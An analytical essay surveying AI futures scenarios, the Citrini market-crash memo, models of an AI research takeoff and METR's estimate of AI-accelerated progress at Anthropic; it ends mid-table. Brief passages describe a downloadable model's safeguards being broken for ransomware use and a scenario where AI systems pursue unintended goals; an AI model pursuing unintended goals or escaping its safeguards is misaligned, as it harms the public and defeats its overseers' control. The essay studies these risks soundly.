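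The other ending begins with one last huge training run that works better than expected. Four months later a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, with safeguards against criminal use. Campaigners ask for regulation, but governments have come to depend on downloadable models for public services, especially in Europe, and see no reason to restrict them. In December 2027 researchers break the safeguards. Criminals use the altered model for ransomware attacks on shops, delivery networks and local councils. America, the EU and China hastily ban the publication of large models in 2028, but nobody can recall the copies already online. This closely matches Collingridge's dilemma, because the technology was easy to control only while it looked harmless and useful.

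In CFG's Big AI scenario, a government does act, but it strengthens the companies it might need to control. Deepfake scandals in 2027 push the United States towards restricting downloadable models, and investors also prefer closed ones. A few large firms end up with most of the market. In one ending, they have so much control over AI that even governments can't challenge them.

The British Government Office for Science separates the effects of technology from those of institutions more clearly. Two of its five scenarios for 2030, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same level of AI, which matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work, labour markets adapt and international standards keep AI mostly secure. In Transformation Economy, companies remove people from most tasks, unemployment spreads and the profits largely go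 abroad. Slow Burn and Open Frontier form a similar pair for a world where AI progress slows.

Only the fifth scenario, Take-Off, has AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economy grows substantially, but many people lose their jobs, and competing developers neglect safety while their AI systems pursue unintended goals. The officials expect barriers to adoption in every scenario, so even in this one some organisations would use AI much less than others.

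### An economy that cannot adjust

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In the memo, American unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini and Shah call it a scenario rather than a prediction, meant to prepare investors for an unlikely but very bad outcome.

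The trouble starts with software companies. AI has become so good at coding that customers can threaten to build their own version of a product they rent, which forces prices down. Many software companies also charge per user, so a customer that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. To protect their profits, software companies lay off staff too and spend part of the savings on AI. Other businesses with many office workers do the same.

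The memo uses an example to explain why a recession wouldn't stop companies from replacing employees with AI. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Weak sales give it a reason to cut costs again, so it buys even more AI. The memo concludes that this spiral has "no natural brake".

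The people losing their jobs in Citrini's scenario are unusually important to the economy because the top tenth of earners, by its figures, account for more than half of American consumer spending. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and thousands of others like her push down pay for existing drivers. Many of the people who lose their jobs live on savings for two or three quarters, so the official figures look better than they should. Citrini links the missing demand to "Ghost GDP", its term for output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't reach ordinary households.

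Finance spreads the damage because lenders had assumed the old economy would last. Private funds had lent heavily to software companies, believing that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In the story, Zendesk, a real maker of customer-service software, defaults on $5 billion. Such funds should be able to absorb losses, since their investors can't suddenly withdraw, but much of their money comes from life insurers and ultimately from household savings. Insurance regulators had long tolerated these investments. When they tighten the rules in November 2027, they do harm by forcing insurers to raise capital or sell assets in the middle of a panic.

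The disruption then spreads to mortgages, which are worth about $13 trillion. Lenders who grant thirty-year mortgages assume that borrowers will keep earning roughly the same income, but even careful borrowers with excellent credit can no longer count on that. By June 2028, more than two years after the first layoffs, the government is only starting to consider proposals.

Citrini and the AI 2027 team make nearly opposite assumptions about adoption. In AI 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 by October 2027, yet unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. Citrini's AI is less powerful than AI 2027's Agent-4, but the economy collapses because companies adopt it immediately and displaced workers find no comparable jobs.

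### How investors and economists reacted

The memo came out on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index fell 822 points, and the *Wall Street Journal* blamed the memo, according to a LessWrong discussion that shares the memo's title, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. American Express fell 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8%, while the S&P 500 lost about 1%. All three companies do badly in the memo and fell much further than the S&P 500, which is fairly good evidence that the memo moved their shares. Its effect on the whole market is harder to judge. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

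Investors were ready to listen. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) pointed out that technologists and economists had already been arguing about these possibilities, but people were now treating them as near-term risks. The episode also shows an institution, the stock market, reacting within a day. Share prices can respond to a frightening story long before anyone knows whether it is right, while mortgage contracts and tax laws stay as they are.

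The most detailed rebuttal came from the trading firm Citadel Securities. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's argument that Citrini mistakenly assumed the economy would adopt AI as fast as the technology improves itself. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. Replacing office workers on this scale would also take vastly more computing power. The extra demand would make computing more expensive, and companies would stop replacing people wherever AI cost more than they did. The memo leaves out this limit, although it would be weak if AI kept getting cheaper as quickly as Citrini assumes.

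Citadel also reported that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the previous year and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". These figures count against the memo's opening, where layoffs begin in early 2026, but they are little help in predicting 2028. John Loeber's critique, *Contra Citrini7*, likewise begins with the advice never to underestimate institutional momentum. On that view, slow companies protect the economy, because the spiral can't start until they replace their staff.

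Other critics doubted that a productivity boom could cause a crash. Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, thought the idea made little sense, and Cingari (2026), in *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, found a growing number of economists who agreed that such booms have historically increased growth. If AI makes goods cheaper, people can buy more of them, and the owners of AI will spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Citadel argued that Citrini's result requires wages to collapse and owners to spend nothing. But technology companies in the memo spend $150–200 billion on data centres every quarter, which undermines the assumption that owners spend nothing.

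However, that spending might not reach the people who had lost their jobs. Some commentators compared the scenario with "Engels' pause", the period around 1800 when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Lichtenberg notes a similar recent pattern in America, where profits have been growing faster than wages. The comparison supports Citrini's claim that workers might miss out on the gains from AI, but not the crash it describes, because British output kept growing.

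Much of the dispute is about how quickly the government would act. One critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion argued that if output rises while consumers can't afford to buy it, central banks and governments know to cut interest rates to zero and then give people money. America sent payments directly to households during the Covid pandemic, and the tax authority still has bank details for much of the population. A defender of the memo replied that there is "a big difference" between what the Federal Reserve can do and what it will do. Even with a 95% chance of a good response, investors would still face a 5% chance of disaster.

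Citrini and the critics could both be right. The critics give good reasons to think the crash is avoidable and therefore unlikely, but Citrini only needed it to be possible. The memo is a much better guide to what might happen if the government did almost nothing for two years than to the likely effects of AI.

| Scenario | Takeoff speed assumed | Which institution lags | What the lag causes |
|---|---|---|---|
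| AI 2027 | Nine months from automated coding to superintelligence | Congress, regulators and company security | China steals a model, and a small committee decides under pressure |
| *Situational Awareness* | About a year or less | Company security, and Washington until about 2027 | Secrets leak before the state takes over |
| CFG, Plateau (worse ending) | No takeoff | Governments that depend on downloadable models | A ban arrives after criminals have the model |
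| Government Office for Science, Take-Off | Rapid acceleration by 2030 | British policy, left out by design | Lost jobs and unsafe AI with no British response |
| Citrini Research | Fast progress, but no defined takeoff | Lenders, insurance regulators and economic policy | Falling demand, defaults and a market crash |

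## What would have to be true for AI progress to take off?

In AI 2027, the progress multiplier rises from 4 to 50 in six months. For progress to keep speeding up like that, each improvement in AI has to speed up work on the next one by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, an improvement leads to bigger improvements in later generations of AI, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. A company can become more productive without changing this number, so a sudden increase in speed isn't proof that a takeoff has begun. If companies all benefit from each other's discoveries, their industry can pass the threshold even when no single company has.

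### How the loop works

Most models of the loop hold the stock of computer chips fixed and estimate how much AI could improve through better software alone. Software here means everything besides chips that improves AI, such as algorithms, training data and the tools that surround an AI model. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, the research workforce doubles. But the next doubling will take more work, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first.

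Eth and Davidson (2025) compare these two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work ever done on the problem. If r is 2, doubling that effort makes software four times as efficient.

Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers doing that work, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long. The doublings therefore get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1.

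Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 months | About 14 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months | About 37 months |
| 1 | The same length | 40 months | No limit |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Almost 18 years | No limit |

The last column includes the first 4 months. In the top two rows, it gives the date by which software would become infinitely good, which can't happen. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about four hours, but training a new model can take months. Fixed hardware can also run only a finite number of different algorithms, and signals take time to cross it. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches such limits, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible. The formula is therefore a guide to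 how a takeoff might begin, and the important unknown is how far software could improve before r drops below 1.

The table also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. They usually don't, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same results. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) allows for this by multiplying the exponent by another number, p. Under its median assumptions, p is about 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last, instead of 11%. If r is slightly above 1, progress would therefore accelerate only slightly.

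Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example where r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the time for the first doubling to one month. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, which they think is roughly the pace of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined. By then AI could already replace human researchers, so even slowing progress could cause a lot of change.

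### Measuring r

The best data come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record the tests they run on proposed changes and measure how much each change improves its play. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. It estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

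Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of problem-solving software. The central estimates were all above 1, but each relied on one average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field, and none was precise enough to rule out a value below 1. Epoch AI gave the chess result more weight. For the whole American economy, it found an r of only about 0.25, so returns to research on software seem unusually high.

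None of these estimates describes AI researchers improving AI on a fixed set of chips. The vision estimate, for example, is about the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, started from the vision estimate and adjusted it for their scenario.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
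|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for easy ideas on ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

They allowed for values from 0.4 to 3.6. Any one of several adjustments could move the estimate across 1. They set the first adjustment at a factor of two, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the estimate would be about 0.6. Eth and Davidson's earlier best guess was 1 to 4, before they accounted for the fixed supply of chips.

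Davidson and Houlden then ran simulations starting from full automation, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assumed this would initially make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They guessed that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. The simulations gave about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

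Those probabilities depend on the initial jump as well as r. A company that starts at eight times the usual pace of software progress can do several years' work before diminishing returns slow it down. Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median forecast published with AI 2027. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers, which seems right because much of it is guesswork.

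### Will there be enough computing power?

A million AIs doing research would still need computers to test their ideas, and they would themselves run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. The biggest disagreement about software-driven takeoffs is probably over how much this would hold the AIs back.

In a later analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models and found a higher central value than for vision, with the whole 90% range above 1. They warned against relying on this estimate because they had measured effort by counting papers on language, although language models borrow important ideas from other fields, including computer vision. They had also assumed that software improved at a constant rate, and the evidence for that is weak.

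Their most important correction was for computing power. They estimated that it accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research, and researchers for one-third. In the simplest formula that combines the two, extra researchers always help, but if computing power stays fixed, the relevant value of r is only a third of the measured one. That puts all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden reduced r by only a quarter for the same reason. Cutting it by two-thirds would have made their final figure about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

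Economists often use a stricter formula, which puts a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this version of the objection. ρ measures how well one input can stand in for another. When ρ is negative, research needs both labour and computing power, and even unlimited superintelligent labour speeds it up only so much. If the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). Research could then go up to 32 times as fast at ρ = −0.2, which would allow a very fast takeoff, but only twice as fast at ρ = −1, which would hardly be a takeoff.

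*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses company data to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Its first model suggested that labour can do so easily. In its second model, which allows for the possibility that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers are almost useless without extra computing power. The data on wages and research computing were limited, but better data wouldn't settle the matter unless they also showed which kind of experiment AI research needs.

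There are good reasons to think researchers can often learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson add that as software gets more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing. Researchers told the AI 2027 team they thought their progress would be about 40% slower with a tenth of their computing power. If progress depended only on computing power, it would be 90% slower.

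However, that was a handful of people imagining a change they hadn't experienced, and a tenfold cut is small compared with what a takeoff would involve. Also, some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. The results would be much better evidence than another estimate of r, but only a few companies could afford to run the test at full scale.

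In practice, the supply of chips would not stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a wider loop, in which AI raises output and some of the proceeds pay for more computing power and data. This loop might sustain a takeoff even if software alone can't. It would probably be slower than a takeoff inside one laboratory, because chips and data centres have to be built, and it would involve many more companies.

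### The last few tasks

AI might automate most of a researcher's job long before all of it. Eth and Davidson consider what happens when AI can do 95% of research tasks. Human researchers could then concentrate on the remaining 5%, giving those tasks 20 times as much effort as before. If every task is essential and none can replace another, research speeds up at most 20-fold, however good AI becomes at the rest. When the human share falls to 1%, that limit rises to 100-fold.

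*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI technology, which increases how much research each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The distinction matters because an AI company could make its models a thousand times cheaper and still have to wait for the same few people to decide what to try next. To remove that delay, it would need AI with new abilities.

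The evidence on how quickly AI would automate the last tasks is indirect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of these obstacles, concludes that hard tasks need not prevent a takeoff if automation advances quickly enough. That is true, but it leaves open whether automation would advance that quickly. AI has recently improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as programming, and choosing a promising research direction is much harder to check.

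### The first AI 2027 forecasts and their critics

The forecasts published with AI 2027 dealt with some of these problems by estimating how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI, then adjusting for AI's help. If people alone would need five years and AI made them ten times faster, the step would take six months. The takeoff supplement applied this method to progress after the "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

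The scenario places two milestones in the nine months between its superhuman coder and superintelligence. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all AI research better than the best people, arrives in August 2027, and a research AI well beyond any human follows in November. In the underlying model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The team derived its figure for diminishing returns from its guess about the first step, so the later, faster steps give that guess little independent support.

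The timelines supplement, which forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, attracted more criticism. One of its methods extrapolated METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon had been doubling every several months. The AI 2027 team gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last.

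In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. A central objection was that this accelerating curve had little support in the data and largely determined the result. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Any number of doublings will then fit within 45 months. If a superhuman coder is 12 doublings away, it arrives in about 32 months. If today's AI can only handle tasks a thousandth as long, the coder is 22 doublings away but arrives just eight months later. With steady doublings, the same change would delay it by almost four years.

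A forecast that hardly depends on how good AI is today should make anyone suspicious. titotal also drew several curves that fitted the recent measurements but implied very different futures. With so few data points, the choice between them depended mostly on theory.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues answered on theoretical grounds that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so a graph of time horizons must reach infinity at some point, which a steady exponential never does. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply. Lifland had already put his own median for the superhuman coder in 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

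The team later found that the timelines model didn't properly account for diminishing returns. In the model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would in effect grow twice as fast forever. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The critics were right that the model was much weaker than its detailed presentation suggested, but its errors don't show that a fast takeoff is impossible.

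### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), combines timelines and takeoff in one simulation. The simulation is based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company doubles both, effective compute rises fourfold.

In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. This speeds up research, but the company still has limited computing power for experiments. The stage ends when AI reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated the effective compute needed to reach AC by extrapolating METR's time horizons.

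The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing what to investigate, designing the right experiments and learning from them. Good taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it helps most when computing power is scarce. This stage ends with the SAR. After that, AI does all the research, and the simulation tracks AI's progress through Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to superintelligence.

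AI Futures Project's version of the r > 1 test is whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. To estimate this, the team compared how much the best researchers and typical ones get out of an experiment, and looked at how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on various measures. With Lifland's median settings, taste doesn't improve fast enough. Without extra computing power or better coding, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as AI 2027's supplement assumed.

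The new model still makes a fast takeoff quite likely, partly because it includes growth in computing power. It gives a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence in under a year. Lifland raised this to 30% after considering things the model leaves out, such as AI improving the design and manufacture of hardware. He also put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%.

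The new model's dates changed more. With median settings, the old timelines model predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, as did the need for computing power to run experiments. Changes to the other settings made up the rest. Correcting how the team modelled AI's contribution to research had more effect than new evidence about AI.

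During 2026, new evidence moved the dates back again.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons grew faster than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | The team added two other ways to estimate the AC date |

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) also explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an AC. He had required an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take a person three years, but a new model impressed him so much that he reduced the task length to one year. Such a judgement can change a forecast as much as a new measurement can.

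In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on that judgement by adding methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. In Kokotajlo's version of the second method, AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, a gain of 1 over working without it. The gain would double every five months, and an AC would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, so the AC would arrive about 21 months later, in May 2028.

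The starting figure is the weak point, because companies rely heavily on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If the true speed-up was 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation gives May 2029. The date changes little for such a large disagreement because it depends so much on the growth rate. But the trend would then have to continue for 33 months instead of 21, and it may well not last that long.

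In the same revision, the team began to simulate the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software. This reduced the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs. The simple formula for r leaves out delays such as this one, which applies even if AI has an unlimited supply of good ideas.

In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress much more than the team had expected. Months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected the SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

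They reached this partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figure. Half of those simulations produced a SAR by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignored any further speed-up from automation, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between methods is some reason to take the forecast seriously, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence.

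The February date deserves less trust than the others because it comes from a small set of simulations with settings the team had thought very unlikely. Nobody had much reason to check that those extreme settings made sense together. The predicted dates moved later when the team also required a smaller speed-up in May 2026, to match what they believed had happened. The team could not decide why the model had been wrong. For instance, it could have underestimated how useful AI is shortly before coding is fully automated, but not what happens after that.

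### Tests that can't be hurried

Even excellent research taste won't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this limits how quickly a superintelligence could produce new physical technology. Better reasoning can reduce the number of wrong ideas people test, but someone still has to test the right ones. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but didn't detect it until 2012.

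Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, used a simple model to estimate how much intelligence speeds up the search for useful ideas. In the model, an intelligent agent picks the best available idea with some probability and otherwise picks at random. Suppose one agent picks the best idea 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. If 10% of all ideas are useful, the first agent finds useful ideas 4.8 times as fast as the second. On a harder problem, where only 1% are useful, it finds them 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can never exceed ninefold (90 divided by 10), however hard the problem is.

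He then simulated agents that had to make a series of discoveries, some of which depended on earlier ones. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent with perfect judgement took about 95 times as long to finish. In these slow fields, an agent with better judgement could have a large advantage over one that wasted many tests, but its progress was still slow.

The ninefold limit is less general than it sounds because it follows from representing intelligence as a probability between 0 and 1 of choosing the best idea on a list. A more intelligent researcher might also think of an idea that wasn't on the list, invent a quicker test, or learn much more from the same experiment. Real laboratories can also run many tests at once. Luuk's point that some necessary tests have a minimum duration is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the ninefold figure.

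He accepts that digital work is different, since a computer can run many tests quickly. Most AI research is digital, so the argument gives little reason to doubt that AI could soon become much better at it. The slow tests in AI research are training runs and large experiments, and how long they take depends on the supply of computing power. Physical testing would matter much more later, when a superintelligent AI tried to design a new medicine or build a better chip factory.

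## Is AI progress speeding up as the scenarios predicted?

AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027, but faster than most forecasters expected. The scenario's central claim is that AI accelerates progress by helping with the research, and until late 2026 outsiders had little evidence about this. In November METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

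### How close reality came to the story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, so on this measure progress was a third as fast as predicted.

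| What they graded | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

In February, the graders estimated that progress across all their categories ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had more data and raised the figure to about 75%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the February figure by about as much, to 75%, or to 84% using the median, though they considered that a worse guide.

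The result for time horizons is also ambiguous. METR's measurements rose 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 timelines model in which AI advances at the story's pace. But the team's original graph contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and the measurements rose only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

The most important measure for a takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research, and this speedup was smaller than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that they overestimated it in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story.

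At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which moved their estimate of the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

That calculation stretches the whole timeline by the same factor, including the part that has not happened yet. The early chapters describe better coding agents, bigger data centres and rising revenue, which someone who expected no takeoff could also have predicted by extending existing trends. The accuracy of those chapters shows that the team understood the industry well, but it is only weak evidence for the explosive growth in the later ones.

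The political predictions for 2026 were less accurate. In the story, China merges its AI companies by the middle of that year, but in their August revision the team thought this had probably not happened. They called their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase.

### Most other forecasters were too slow

A scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred was still more accurate than most of the alternatives. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised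 within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

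Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

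Todd is partly evaluating his own forecasts, some of which were informal. Most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue, so a forecaster could have greatly underestimated AI's progress on FrontierMath and still be right that AI will struggle to run a research programme. But the forecasts that missed were so consistently too low that they weaken any argument against fast progress based on most experts not expecting it.

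Kokotajlo and Lifland were among those who had to correct their forecasts, moving their expected dates later during 2025 and then earlier in April 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but new measurements led Kokotajlo to change this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. If coding automation is ten doublings away, changing the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings it forward by 15 months. Their median dates for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. These were still forecasts of acceleration based on a fairly steady trend, and showing whether the acceleration had begun required data from inside a company.

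### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

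They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

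The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index underrated Anthropic's older models, which would make the later improvement look bigger than it was. The other is that rivals tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. It is unclear which explanation is right, so 1.9 is best treated as a rough estimate.

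Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest ordinary progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. He thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. If he is right, outsiders who see only released products will notice an acceleration late.

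METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

It is reasonable to ask for evidence on this point, because AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of ability and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024 and covers much of that earlier speed-up, so the new doubling seems to be in addition to it.

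The result surprised people who follow AI progress closely. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### From a doubling to 1.7

METR's figures imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain, AI adds 0.72 to the old rate, which gives 1.72. Starting from 2 instead of 1.9 gives 1.8 by the same method, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if the causes' effects multiply rather than add.

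Using the figure of 1.7, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of AI 2027. This lead depends on how one compares the figure with the scenario. Algorithms supply only half of AI progress in AI 2027, so an overall pace of 1.7 requires them to improve 2.4 times as fast as usual (half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7). OpenBrain's multiplier for algorithms in the scenario is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4 in November 2026 would be roughly on schedule.

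Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Faster researchers don't directly increase the computing power used to train models, so they speed up only the part of progress that comes from algorithms. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If researchers and experiments matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speed-up.

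| | Staff 1.7 times as fast | Progress 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
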